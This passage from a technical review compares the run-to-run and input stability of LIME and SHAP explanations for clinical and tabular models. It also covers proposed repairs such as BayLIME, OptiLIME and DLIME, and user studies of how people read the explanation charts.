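The gains were largest where ordinary LIME was least stable. For the 50 sepsis patients, with a limit of 100,000 perturbations, the average Jaccard index rose from 0.34 to 0.99 for the top five inputs, but reached only 0.78 for the top three. With the same limit, the index for the support vector machine rose from 0.18 to 0.67. For the random forest, Zhou and colleagues set the limit at 10,000, twice the package's default number of perturbations. The index for the single patient rose from 0.59 to 0.85, but the average over 50 patients rose only from 0.80 to 0.84. The single patient's first four places were identical in every run, but the fifth still alternated between two inputs with nearly equal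 effects.

The drawback is that computing time grows in proportion to the number of perturbations. At the speed Ribeiro and colleagues reported in 2016, 100,000 perturbations would have taken about a minute for a large random forest. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a linear model with a few inputs might not be suitable for approximating a recurrent network, so the sepsis explanations could be almost perfectly repeatable and still describe the model poorly.

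### Tuning the kernel width

*OptiLIME* searches for the widest kernel that still reaches a chosen R². It tested this search on NHANES I, a US health survey with 79 measurements for 14,407 people, using a boosted tree model of the risk of death over 20 years. The required R² was 0.9, much higher than the surrogates reached in Patel's census experiment.

The search found a fairly wide kernel for a 65-year-old. It had to use a narrower one for a 49-year-old, probably because the model was less linear around that person, and both of Visani's stability indices were low in that case. The method finds the most stable explanation at a given fit, but that explanation may still be unstable. Zhou and colleagues add that tuning the width does not reduce the noise at any particular width.

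The search took 123 seconds for one person and 147 for the other. That is acceptable for a researcher checking a few cases but slow for a ward round.

### Adding prior knowledge

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, start from an estimate of each weight that does not depend on the random draw. This estimate, called a *prior*, can come from LIME explanations of similar cases or from a different explanation method. BayLIME then combines it with the result of the new run. In the simplest case, with one input and equally weighted perturbations, the combined weight is

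λ/(λ + αn) × prior + αn/(λ + αn) × new estimate

Here n is the number of perturbations, adjusted for their proximity weights, λ measures confidence in the prior, and α measures how precisely the surrogate fits the model's outputs. Suppose λ/α is 200, so the prior counts as much as 200 perturbations. With 200 new perturbations, the prior and the new estimate each contribute half. If the prior for lactate is 0.10 and the new estimate is 0.20, lactate's bar is 0.15, and it varies half as much between runs as it would without the prior. With 5,000 perturbations, the prior contributes about 4%.

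Zhao and colleagues explained Boston house-price predictions 200 times with each method and used Kendall's W to measure how well the rankings agreed. For ordinary LIME, W was very low with fewer than about 200 perturbations and then rose quickly. Giving BayLIME an informative prior mainly helped when there were few perturbations, where it kept W higher. A version of BayLIME without prior knowledge did no better than LIME.

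A good prior can also make explanations more accurate. In one test, Zhao and colleagues used image classifiers that an attacker had altered to give a wrong answer when an image contained a small mark, the hidden trigger, so they knew what the right explanation was. When they took the prior from an imperfect trigger detector, the overlap between the highlighted area and the true trigger rose from 0.385 to 0.406 for one attack and from 0.599 to 0.637 for another.

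Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that with a bad prior, BayLIME could give explanations that are "consistently and robustly bad". In a hospital, a prior based on similar patients would pull each patient's chart towards what is typical for that group. The chart would vary less between runs, but the bar for the measurement that makes the patient unusual could shrink.

There is also less reason to use so few perturbations now than there was in 2020. Zhao and colleagues needed about 20 seconds for 100 perturbations with Inception V3. In 2026, Lindl and colleagues explained the same kind of network in 4.4 seconds on a modern graphics processor, using LIME's default settings (typically 1,000 perturbations).

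### Removing the random draw

*DLIME* (2019), a method designed for computer-aided diagnosis, uses real training patients instead of artificial copies. It groups the training patients into clusters of similar cases. For a new patient, it finds the nearest training patients, picks the cluster most of them belong to, and fits the linear surrogate to everyone in that cluster. The same patient then gets the same explanation every time. Because the surrogate is fitted to real patients, it also avoids impossible combinations of values.

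The drawback is that DLIME has much less data to learn from. LIME uses 5,000 perturbations, while the whole breast cancer dataset has 569 cases and a single cluster has fewer. Visani and colleagues point out that DLIME may approximate the model badly in regions with few training patients, which is where unusual patients are. Zhou and colleagues add that cluster quality depends on dataset size and that the method needs access to the training data. A hospital that buys a model from a vendor may not have those data.

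DLIME removes the variation between runs, but its explanations still depend on which patients happened to be in the training sample. A different year's admissions could produce different clusters and different bars, which rerunning DLIME on the same data cannot reveal.

### Newer repairs and the standard software

Recent work has changed other parts of the procedure. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) adds neural decision trees to LIME and describes five earlier repairs as its main competitors, including DLIME, BayLIME, OptiLIME and GLIME. GLIME builds the proximity kernel into the sampling, so it draws copies near the case from the start and avoids LIME's trouble with narrow kernels. GMM-LIME also changes the sampling, to make the copies follow the structure of the data more closely.

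Lindl and colleagues found that more realistic perturbations can make explanations less stable. Ordinary LIME covers a missing patch with its average colour, which looks unnatural. Their method, LILI, fills the patch with plausible scenery from an image-generating network. In its best setting, LILI scored better than LIME at identifying the regions the classifier needs, but its mean W was lower, at 0.852 compared with 0.889. LIME-G, an older method of the same kind, reached only 0.723. Lindl and colleagues suggest that stability is lower partly because the generated content of one patch depends on which other patches are missing. LILI also took about 12 seconds per explanation, nearly three times as long as LIME.

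None of these repairs is the default for tables of numbers in the standard Python package, which still draws a fixed number of random perturbations and uses a kernel width that depends only on the number of inputs. The code for S-LIME, OptiLIME and BayLIME is in separate research repositories, so a hospital that wants one of them has to install and maintain it alongside the standard package. *Regional Explanations* (2026) still lists variation between runs among LIME's limitations. Users of the standard package can raise the number of perturbations themselves, which S-LIME does automatically.

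## LIME and SHAP tested on the same models

A hospital worried about LIME's instability could switch to SHAP. In most experiments that run both methods on the same model, SHAP varies less from run to run, but results conflict on how the two methods explain predictions for similar patients.

Patel's census experiment is the most carefully controlled of these comparisons. Patel trained a random forest once and kept it fixed, so retraining could not change the explanations. Patel then explained the model's prediction for each of 120 people three times with KernelSHAP and five times with LIME, using a new random seed each time.

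### The noise floor

Patel first measured how much the explanations varied when only the random seed changed, an amount called the *noise floor*. If another change moves an explanation by less than the noise floor, a user comparing one chart from before and one from after can't distinguish its effect from that of an ordinary rerun.

SHAP's value for age typically moved by 0.0003 between runs, or 0.03 percentage points of predicted probability. LIME's weight for age moved by 0.0022, but that figure is in different units because LIME's weights are slopes when binning is off. Patel therefore also divided each movement by the total length of the bars. On that scale, LIME was about five times as noisy. LIME's ranking of the 12 inputs also varied more, with a typical rank correlation of 0.944 between two runs, against 0.997 for SHAP.

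Patel then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band. There were six versions, using three, five or ten bands that either were equally wide or held equal numbers of people. With three equally wide bands, everyone up to age 41 entered the model as a 29-year-old. Across the six versions, LIME's explanations varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between repeats as SHAP's.

The table shows how far the bands moved each method's value for age, as a multiple of that method's own noise floor.

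| Age bands | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 3, equally wide | 59 | 3.2 |
| 5, equally wide | 9.1 | 0.59 |
| 10, equally wide | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3, equal numbers of people | 17 | 1.15 |
| 5, equal numbers of people | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 10, equal numbers of people | 2.4 | 0.10 |

SHAP's value moved by more than its noise floor in all six versions, and LIME's in only two. (If the movements are expressed as shares of the bars' total length, LIME's count drops to one.)

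This does not mean LIME copes better with coarse data. Patel used the same seed for the original and the banded explanation, so LIME drew the same perturbations both times, while the noise floor compares different seeds. A ratio of 0.06 therefore means the bands have a small effect compared with LIME's noise, not that they have no effect. SHAP's ratios are high partly because its noise is low. SHAP's largest typical change, 59 times the floor, was about two percentage points of probability.

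Patel offers three possible reasons for the difference, but the experiment can't show which of them apply. First, SHAP's bars must add up to the prediction, so when the prediction changes, some bar usually has to change too, whereas LIME's intercept can absorb the change. Second, LIME fits a straight line to an output that now moves in steps, which may smooth them out. Third, LIME's noise may hide a real response.

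Putting ages into bands also changed their values, not just their format. Patel proved that for KernelSHAP, this is exactly equivalent to explaining the original model for a person of a different age, against reference people whose ages have also changed. The forest receives an age of 29 instead of 20, and a faithful explanation should reflect that. The repeated runs therefore measure only run-to-run instability, but the age-band test mixes sensitivity to the input with sensitivity to the settings.

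The bands hardly affected the predictions, moving at most 5.8% of people to the other income class. But for between 45% and 94% of people, depending on the version, the class stayed the same while the SHAP value for age moved further than it did in 95% of reruns. A hospital that changed how it records age and checked only the model's accuracy would miss this shift in SHAP values. So would a doctor who reads only the names of the top three inputs, because these typically stayed the same for both methods.

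### Unequal computing budgets

SHAP used 60,000 model outputs per explanation (1,500 coalitions times 40 background rows), compared with 5,000 for LIME. With 12 times as many perturbations, LIME's noise should fall by a factor of about 3.5 under the square-root rule, which is in the middle of the reported range of 2.5 to 4.6. SHAP's advantage in this experiment may therefore come largely from using more model outputs.

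The gap is still relevant for a hospital that keeps the default settings. LIME's default is 5,000 perturbations, the same number Patel used. SHAP's default for 12 inputs is about 2,070 coalitions, more than the 1,500 Patel used.

### Other repeated-run comparisons

*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* also compares run-to-run instability. In its main experiments, both methods used the same sample-size setting and explained 50 cases from each of four datasets, 50 times per case. The score is how many inputs, starting from the top of the ranking, have values that stay clearly apart across the runs. For example, if lactate's bar always falls between 0.17 and 0.19 and age's between 0.13 and 0.15, a reader can rely on their order. If the two ranges largely overlap, the count stops there.

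With random forests, SHAP scored higher than LIME on every case in the diabetes and customer-churn datasets, where SHAP's values were almost identical in every run. SHAP also scored higher on 84% of the cases in the Mobile dataset. In the heart disease dataset, SHAP scored higher on 64% of the cases and LIME on 26%.

Yaacov, Blake and Chockler (2026), in *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions*, found the two methods more evenly matched. Their models predict how a process will end from the sequence of events so far, such as the steps in a sepsis patient's care. They ran each method ten times on ten cases from each of 22 datasets. For each run, they added events in order of importance until the list was enough to determine the prediction, and measured how much the lists from different runs overlapped. With a neural network, SHAP was more stable on five datasets and LIME on five.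 On the other 12, SHAP ran out of memory on a computer with 32 gigabytes.

Three of LIME's five wins are weak evidence in its favor because its lists were so long. On those datasets, they contained 76% to 89% of all the events in the case. Two random lists of that length would share about the same proportion of their events, so LIME's overlap scores of 77% to 83% are about what chance would produce. SHAP's lists contained 11% to 20% of the events and scored 23% to 34%, which is poor but better than chance.

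Those three datasets have between 319 and 396 event types. With so many possible inputs, KernelSHAP can sample only a tiny fraction of the coalitions, so its low scores are not surprising. The three sepsis datasets have only 15 event types. SHAP was steadier than LIME on two of them with the neural network and on all three with boosted trees.

### The local Lipschitz test

Repeated runs reveal nothing about input sensitivity, which requires a comparison between similar cases. The standard test comes from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*. They argued that an explanation is valid around a case only if it stays roughly constant nearby. Their measure, the *local Lipschitz estimate*, is

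L(x) = max over x′ within ε of x of [ ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ ]

Here x is the case, x′ is a neighbour no further away than ε, and e(x) is the explanation written as a list of numbers, one per input. The double bars mean straight-line distance. The formula divides the change in the explanation by the change in the case, and L is the largest such ratio in the neighbourhood. A low L means a stable explanation, but no set value counts as stable enough, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used L only to compare methods.

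In one study, LIME and SHAP both gave stable explanations of a linear classifier of two-dimensional points. When a small neural network replaced the linear classifier, both methods' explanations varied considerably between some neighbouring points and often contradicted each other. Adding slight random noise to images of handwritten digits barely changed the classifier's confidence but did change the explanations, most of all those from LIME and from a method that blanks out parts of the image.

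For tables of numbers, they explained random forests, whose output moves in steps, which makes the estimate hard to interpret. The two patients described earlier have creatinine levels of 1.49 and 1.51 mg/dL, on either side of the model's threshold of 1.5. Their exact SHAP explanations are 0.38 apart and the patients are 0.02 apart, so the ratio is 19. If their creatinine levels were 1.499 and 1.501, the ratio would be 190. For a model with steps, the estimate therefore depends on how close the search gets to a threshold.

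Sampling noise can also inflate the estimate. Suppose rerunning LIME on one patient moves the explanation by 0.01. Two patients who are 0.001 apart would then get a ratio of about 10 even if LIME did not react to the difference between them. Keeping the largest ratio makes this worse, because it tends to select the neighbour whose explanation moved most by chance. The 2018 experiments did not subtract this noise, so their LIME results combine sensitivity to the input with variation between runs.

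### Two later tests with opposite results

The local Lipschitz estimate treats a jump in the least important input like a jump in the most important one. Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, proposed a score that gives more weight to the top of the chart. They add random noise of about 3% to each numerical input, explain the altered case, and repeat this 20 times. The score is

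1 − (average weighted change in the bars) / (weighted size of the original bars)

An input's weight is proportional to 1 divided by its rank, so the second input counts half as much as the first. For four inputs, the weights are 0.48, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.12. Suppose noise changes the deterioration patient's bars from 22, 18, 14 and −4 to 20, 19, 14 and −3. The weighted change is 1.32 and the weighted size is 17.6, so the score for this copy is 1 − 1.32/17.6 = 0.925.

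They tested four kinds of tree model on three business datasets. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the four models.

| Dataset | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Customers leaving a telephone company | 0.85–0.95 | 0.80–0.83 |
| German credit applicants | 0.89–0.97 | 0.64–0.79 |
| Employees leaving a company | 0.81–0.96 | 0.52–0.75 |

LIME scored lower than SHAP in all 12 pairings of model and dataset. But SHAP had an advantage because it used TreeExplainer, which does no sampling. LIME drew new perturbations for every noisy copy of an input, so its score would fall below 1 even if no noise were added. Without a baseline score for LIME on repeated runs with unchanged inputs, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from sensitivity to the input.

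SHAP's scores also depended on how the model was trained. Few employees in the third dataset had left, so Văduva and colleagues tried adding artificial examples of leavers to the training data, a common remedy for rare outcomes. For LightGBM, a form of gradient boosting, SHAP's score fell from 0.94 to 0.70, although the model's accuracy rose slightly.

In *Beyond single-model XAI*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) also measured input sensitivity, but on neural networks. They created up to 100 realistic variants of each case that the network assigned to the same class as the original, explained every variant, and calculated the rank correlation between each variant's explanation and the original's. The methods they tested included DeepLIFT, which works backwards through a neural network's layers to divide the difference between the network's output and a reference output among the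 inputs.

| Dataset | LIME | SHAP | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census income) | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Bank | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| HELOC | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| Cancer | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| White wine | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.93 |

LIME and SHAP both did badly compared with DeepLIFT, and SHAP did worse than LIME on all five datasets. Vascotto and colleagues concluded that both methods are unstable and left them out of the combined explanations they were designing.

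Differences between the models may explain why these results conflict with those from the business datasets. TreeExplainer works only on tree models, so it could not compute SHAP values for these neural networks. Vascotto and colleagues do not name the version of SHAP they used or report a noise floor, so sampling may account for some of SHAP's low scores. Their rank correlation also counts a swap between two negligible inputs as heavily as a swap between the top two, which the business score was designed to avoid. DeepLIFT involves no random sampling, which helps it in tests like this. But most hospitals could not use it as a substitute, because it needs access to a neural network's internals and most clinical models in the health-record papers are tree models.

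### When an explanation should change

A defender of SHAP can reply that a faithful explanation has to change wherever the model's behavior changes, as it did for the two creatinine patients.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raised this objection themselves and thought the answer depends on the purpose of the explanation. An engineer debugging the model needs an exact account of what drove the output, including any erratic behaviour. Someone trying to understand the underlying phenomenon needs the factors the model uses consistently, so the explanation should perhaps be even more stable than the model. A doctor could want either. The jump at 1.5 mg/dL matters if the doctor is deciding whether to trust this prediction, but it is a distraction if the doctor wants to know what generally puts such patients at risk.

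A stability measure can allow for jumps in the model's own output by dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the output instead of the change in the input. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* describes a measure of this type, one of several proposed by critics who objected that the Lipschitz test assumes the model treats similar cases similarly. In a simplified version for the two creatinine patients, the explanation changes by 0.38 and the risk by 0.50, so the ratio is 0.76 however close the patients are to the threshold.

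Văduva and colleagues checked how much their score reflected the stability of the predictions. For random forests, the score and prediction stability had a correlation of 0.72, so they shared about half of their variation. For the three kinds of gradient boosting, they shared only 11% to 20%. In many of these cases, the SHAP values changed even though the prediction barely did.

The SHAP values were exact, so sampling noise can't explain that. But SHAP isn't necessarily at fault, because a model can reach the same 70% in different ways. For instance, a slightly higher breathing rate might add four points while a slightly lower lactate removes four. A faithful explanation should then change even though the prediction does not. Patel declines to say whether SHAP's stronger response to the age bands is a strength or a flaw, because that depends on whether the user wants an explanation of the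 exact input the model received or of the person's age in general.

### Why the two methods can disagree

LIME and SHAP can rank the same inputs differently even when neither has any sampling noise. Take a model with three risk factors, where A is high creatinine, B is low blood pressure and C is raised lactate:

Risk = 0.10 + 0.25A + 0.45BC

Low blood pressure and raised lactate affect the risk only when both are present. Our patient has all three problems and a risk of 0.80, and the reference patient has none of the problems. As before, LIME halves a copy's weight for each problem the copy lacks. Both methods use all eight possible copies.

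| Method | High creatinine | Low blood pressure | Raised lactate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| LIME | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

SHAP ranks creatinine first, while LIME ranks it last. SHAP divides 0.45 equally between low blood pressure and raised lactate because they contribute equally, so each gets 0.225. LIME averages the effect of low blood pressure over its altered copies of the patient's data. That effect is 0.45 when lactate is raised and zero when it isn't, and the copies with raised lactate carry two-thirds of the weight, so the average is 0.30. Both calculations are correct, so a doctor comparing the two charts would have no reason to reject either.

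### Disagreement in a diabetes model

*Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* (Nanda Kishore and Navaneethan, 2026) compared how SHAP and LIME ranked 12 inputs in a model that predicts diabetes. The rank correlation between the two methods was 0.24 according to the abstract and results table, although the introduction gives 0.11 as the highest correlation between any two of the paper's methods. With only 12 inputs, a correlation has to exceed 0.576 to be statistically significant, so a result of 0.24 is compatible with no relationship or a moderate one.

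The rankings describe each input's overall importance, and LIME's ranking is based on 150 patients. So they don't show how often the two methods would disagree about an individual patient, which is what matters for a bedside chart.

Among the inputs the paper discusses in detail, SHAP and LIME differed most on heart disease, which SHAP ranked 12th and LIME 4th. SHAP ranked self-reported high blood pressure 1st, while LIME ranked it 8th. Nanda Kishore and Navaneethan attribute the blood pressure gap to interactions. They say that high blood pressure matters most in patients who also have high cholesterol and diagnosed hypertension, and that LIME's linear surrogate can't represent such combinations.

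The cholesterol part of this account is plausible, but the hypertension part is doubtful. The researchers merged 100,000 clinical records with 253,680 responses to a telephone survey. Diagnosed hypertension appeared only in the clinical records and high blood pressure only in the survey, so no patient had real values for both. The software replaced each missing value with the median. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from how LIME and SHAP handle these filled-in values.

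The same paper shows how an explanation can describe the wrong model. Its proposed system calculates most patients' risk by combining a random forest with two gradient boosting models, but takes the SHAP values from the forest alone. The forest has a negative coefficient in the fitted combination, so a higher risk from the forest lowers the final risk if the other two models' outputs stay the same. An input with a long SHAP bar towards diabetes may therefore have lowered the patient's final risk.

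### Checking explanations against known answers

When the two methods disagree, researchers usually have no right answer to check them against. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by using two simple kinds of model, logistic regression and naive Bayes. In both, the log-odds are a sum of one term per input, so the terms can serve as the right answer. If a logistic regression has a coefficient of 0.1 for breathing rate, a rate of 28 contributes 2.8 to the log-odds.

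The comparison covered 20 datasets, with LIME and SHAP each using 5,000 samples per explanation. The table gives the averages. The first two columns show the rank correlation with the true terms, where higher is better, and the last two show the local Lipschitz estimate, where lower means more stable.

| Model | LIME, accuracy | SHAP, accuracy | LIME, Lipschitz | SHAP, Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
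| Logistic regression | 0.50 | 0.40 | 2.17 | 0.17 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.55 | 0.40 | 2.62 | 0.44 |

SHAP was much more stable than LIME, but LIME came closer to the true terms. A simpler method replaces one input at a time with values from other cases and records the average change in the output. It did better than either on the same accuracy measure, with averages of 0.55 and 0.63.

LIME's lead in accuracy depends partly on how the inputs are scaled. The figures above are for inputs rescaled to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. When Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues rescaled the inputs to run from 0 to 1 instead, LIME's correlation for logistic regression fell to 0.15 and SHAP's stayed at 0.40, although the models predicted about equally well. Their standard of truth also favours explanations that measure each input from zero. A term such as 0.1 × 28 measures breathing rate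 from zero, while SHAP measures it from the average of the background data, so some of SHAP's apparent error may come from the different starting point.

LIME and SHAP can both be wrong even when they agree. Patel cites research showing that someone can deliberately build a biased model for which both methods give harmless-looking explanations.

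## Experiments with readers who are not clinicians

Even a faithful and stable explanation doesn't help a reader who misunderstands it. The papers that introduced LIME and SHAP both included tests with people, but none of the tests involved reading the kind of bar chart shown beside a risk score.

### Spotting a bad classifier with LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues ran three tests. For the first two, they hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. The workers had basic knowledge of religion and no expertise in machine learning. They examined the classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christian and atheist using words such as "Posting". The researchers had also trained a second version after removing many of these words by hand. The original was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%), but the cleaned version was more accurate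 on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects (69.0% against 57.3%).

In the first test, each worker saw both classifiers' explanations for six posts, with six words per explanation, and chose the classifier that would do better in the real world. There were four conditions with 100 workers each, two using LIME and two using a simpler method that deletes influential words until the prediction changes. Workers did well in all four conditions and better with LIME. They also did much better when the software picked posts whose explanations together covered many important words than when it picked posts at random.

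The second test asked workers to repair the worse classifier by marking words it should ignore. Ten people started, and Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier once for each person. Five new workers examined each retrained classifier, and a third round brought the total to 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages improved after less than 11 minutes of work on each path through the three rounds. The workers largely agreed on which words to remove, with at least half of them marking 174 of the about 200 words removed.

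The third test used 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The students first saw ten of its predictions, including two mistakes (a husky in snow and a wolf without snow). Of the 27 students, 10 then trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations for the same photographs, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

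These results support LIME as a tool for finding faults, but the tasks were easier than reading a medical chart. A worker only had to notice that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism, and could ignore the size of the weights. A patient cannot judge lactate in the same way. The husky test also had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change. It also didn't include a good classifier, so it can't show whether the explanations helped students tell good models from bad ones or just made them more suspicious.

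### Dividing credit as SHAP does

Lundberg and Lee assumed instead that a good explanation of a simple model should match the one people give once they understand the model. They described two small models to Mechanical Turk workers and asked them to divide each model's output among its inputs.

The first model gave a sickness score of 5 to someone with only a fever or only a cough, 2 to someone with both, and 0 to someone with neither. For a person with both, SHAP gives each symptom 1, the average of the 5 points it contributes when it is added first and the 3 it takes away when it is added second. With the kernel from the two-factor example, LIME would give each symptom −0.33, because it puts more weight on copies that keep the other symptom, and adding a symptom to those copies lowers the score.

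The second model was a story about three men whose profit depended on the best score among them. They got 5, 4 and 0 questions right, so they earned $5. Shapley's rule divides this into $3, $2 and nothing. In both tests, with 30 and 52 people, the most common answer agreed much more closely with SHAP than with the other methods.

This suggests that many people find Shapley's rule a natural way to divide credit. But the workers already knew the whole model and were asked to produce an explanation, so the test does not show whether anyone could use a SHAP chart to work out what a model does. The comparison also used only the most common answer, which leaves out everyone who divided the credit differently.

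### Reading the charts themselves

Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023), in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, tested how well people read LIME and SHAP charts. They recruited 46 people with technical backgrounds, 34 of whom had no experience with this type of explanation method, and randomly assigned 24 to LIME and 22 to SHAP. The charts explained a neural network that used five inputs to classify Boston homes as low, medium or high price.

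In a trial run, participants relied on their existing beliefs about inputs such as the crime rate instead of reading the explanation, so Jalali and colleagues renamed the inputs F1 to F5. This made the scores a better measure of how well participants read the charts, but it also prevented them from using background knowledge the way the doctor in the LIME paper's flu example was supposed to.

In the comprehension task, each participant saw three explained low-price homes, then answered four questions about each of two new ones, such as how the value of F1 affected the probability of a low price. A right answer earned 2 points, a wrong one lost 1, and "I do not know" scored 0. In the second task, participants saw one explained home from each price class and predicted the model's output for two new homes, both of which it had misclassified. The third task repeated those questions after participants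 had seen more explained examples near the *decision boundary*, the point where the model switches from one class to another. The model had misclassified some of these homes.

| Measure | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension, both homes | 11.42 | 13.73 |
| Comprehension, confident prediction | 5.42 | 8.18 |
| Comprehension, prediction near the boundary | 6.00 | 5.55 |
| Model's output predicted correctly, before extra examples | 20 of 48 | 15 of 44 |
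| Model's output predicted correctly, after extra examples | 31 of 48 | 23 of 44 |

The overall difference in comprehension has a p-value of 0.12. If the two methods were equally easy to read, a gap at least this large would appear in about one experiment in eight. Jalali and colleagues concluded that the methods are equally comprehensible, but this result can't establish that. Their test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 points in LIME's favour to 5.3 points in SHAP's, so SHAP could be considerably easier to read.

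Participants who read SHAP explanations scored clearly higher than those who read LIME explanations on the home that the model classified confidently, partly because LIME readers often answered "I do not know" to the question about F3. SHAP readers no longer had that lead on the home near the decision boundary. Everyone answered questions about the confident prediction first, so practice should have raised the second score, which makes the drop in SHAP readers' scores more convincing. But there was only one home of each kind, and the second may have been harder for an unrelated reason. If the pattern holds for medical charts, it would be a problem, because readers most need an explanation when a prediction is borderline.

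Both groups struggled to predict the model's output. Before the extra examples, they were right 42% and 34% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing among the three classes. Many SHAP readers correctly judged the home's true price class but did not foresee the model's mistake, so they may have been reasoning about the home rather than the model. One LIME reader admitted to relying on the plot of each home's values and comparing it with the labelled examples.

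After the extra examples, these figures rose to 65% for LIME and 52% for SHAP. LIME's readers then did significantly better than SHAP's on the full task score, which also gave credit for partial answers (p = 0.029), but the two groups' counts of right and wrong predictions did not differ significantly. Some of the improvement may be due to practice, because the questions and homes were the same both times and no group repeated the task without the extra examples. Still, it's plausible that people learn more about a model from seeing where it fails than from another explanation of a success.

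### What confused readers about the format

Jalali's participants also said that what confused them about LIME was mostly the ranges beside the bars. One low-price home might have "0.26 < F1 < 0.36" and another "F1 < 0.26", and participants could not see why the model needed different conditions to reach the same answer. One participant was puzzled that the same range appeared for homes in different classes.

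The researchers told this participant that the ranges depended on interactions between the inputs. In LIME's default version, the ranges are the quartile ranges of the training data and don't depend on interactions. If researchers studying LIME can misread its labels, we shouldn't expect nurses to read them correctly.

The ranges did help readers predict what the model would do from F1 alone. Readers shown LIME answered this one question correctly more often than those shown SHAP, because LIME's chart gave them a threshold. Those shown SHAP struggled to work out how high F1 had to be before it counted in favour of a class.

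The main problem with SHAP was the scale. The software stretches each plot to fill the available space, so the bars look long even when every contribution is small. A reader comparing two patients may see equally long bars for lactate when one stands for 2 percentage points and the other for 20. Eight participants complained about the number of bars or the changing scale, and Jalali and colleagues recommend a fixed scale for all cases. That would make the charts comparable between patients, but some charts would be nearly empty.

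LIME's chart showed when an input made the predicted class less likely, but not which of the other two classes became more likely. SHAP's plots covered all three classes. A hospital model that predicts a single risk doesn't have this problem, because there are only two outcomes.

### Lay readers and medical images

Testing whether an explanation improves people's decisions is stricter than testing whether they can answer questions about a chart correctly. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human Decision-Support System in Medical Domain*, Knapič, Malhi and colleagues (2021) asked 60 people from a university, most with science or technology backgrounds, to judge whether gut images from a swallowed capsule camera showed bleeding.

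Each participant judged 16 images without help and then the same 16 with explanations from one method. The explanations marked areas of the image but did not show the model's answer. Participants then looked at 12 new explanations, five of them deliberately wrong, and said which were correct.

Besides LIME and SHAP, the study used *contextual importance and utility* (CIU). CIU changes one input, keeps the others fixed, and records the lowest and highest outputs, without fitting a surrogate model. In the two-factor model, changing creatinine alone varies our patient's risk between 0.20 and 0.70. Creatinine's importance is therefore 0.50, and its utility is 1 because the patient's value gives the highest risk in that range.

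| Average per participant | LIME | SHAP | CIU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions without explanation (of 16) | 13.95 | 14.05 | 14.30 |
| Correct decisions with explanation (of 16) | 14.15 | 13.40 | 14.90 |
| Explanations judged correctly (of 12) | 8.85 | 8.65 | 10.25 |
| Satisfaction (0 to 5) | 2.00 | 3.20 | 3.75 |
| Minutes to complete the study | 15.6 | 23.2 | 16.3 |

None of the three methods significantly changed the number of correct decisions. Participants already got about 14 of the 16 images right on their own, so there was little room for improvement. The same people made both sets of decisions, but Knapič and colleagues used a statistical test meant for separate groups, which makes a small effect harder to detect.

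Readers were worse at spotting wrong explanations than their scores suggest. Someone who called all 12 explanations correct would score 7, and readers of LIME and SHAP averaged less than 2 points more than that. Readers of CIU scored significantly higher than readers of LIME, but their lead over readers of SHAP was not significant on a two-sided test. Kary Främling, who co-wrote the study, developed CIU, so an independent replication would be valuable.

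Satisfaction with the explanations was a poor predictor of performance. SHAP's readers were significantly more satisfied than LIME's, yet they took about 50% longer and made slightly fewer correct decisions than they had without help. Within the LIME group, the least satisfied readers tended to make the most correct decisions, perhaps because they noticed that LIME's outlines often missed part of the relevant area. SHAP's images were busier, with green and red patches for both possible answers, so its readers may have been slower because they struggled with the display rather than the underlying values.

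### Chart or text

Most comparisons of explanation methods have difficulty separating the effect of an explanation's content from that of its format, because each method has its own style of display. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these effects in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*. They used QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's cancer risk, and invented patients with symptoms that might indicate cancer of the stomach or oesophagus. Their readers were 94 members of the public and 69 medical students.

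The researchers compared SHAP with a simpler calculation called *occlusion*, which replaces one of the patient's values with that of a healthy reference patient, keeps the others unchanged, and measures how far the predicted risk falls. In the two-factor model, occlusion gives creatinine 0.50 and low blood pressure 0.40. These numbers show how much the model's output would fall if that one measurement were normal, which readers often wrongly think SHAP values show. The drawback is that occlusion values don't add up to the overall difference in risk between the two patients. One invented patient, a 65-year-old smoker with difficulty swallowing, had a predicted risk of 31.9%, but her six occlusion values totaled about 108 percentage points. Several of her risk factors reinforce each other, and occlusion counts their shared effect once for each factor.

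Every participant rated how well they thought they understood SHAP charts and one of two occlusion formats, either a chart or a list of sentences such as "indigestion increased this risk by 22.111%". The table shows these ratings on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Readers | SHAP chart | Occlusion chart | Occlusion text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 5.62 | 5.49 | 6.55 |
| Medical students | 6.18 | 6.81 | 6.73 |

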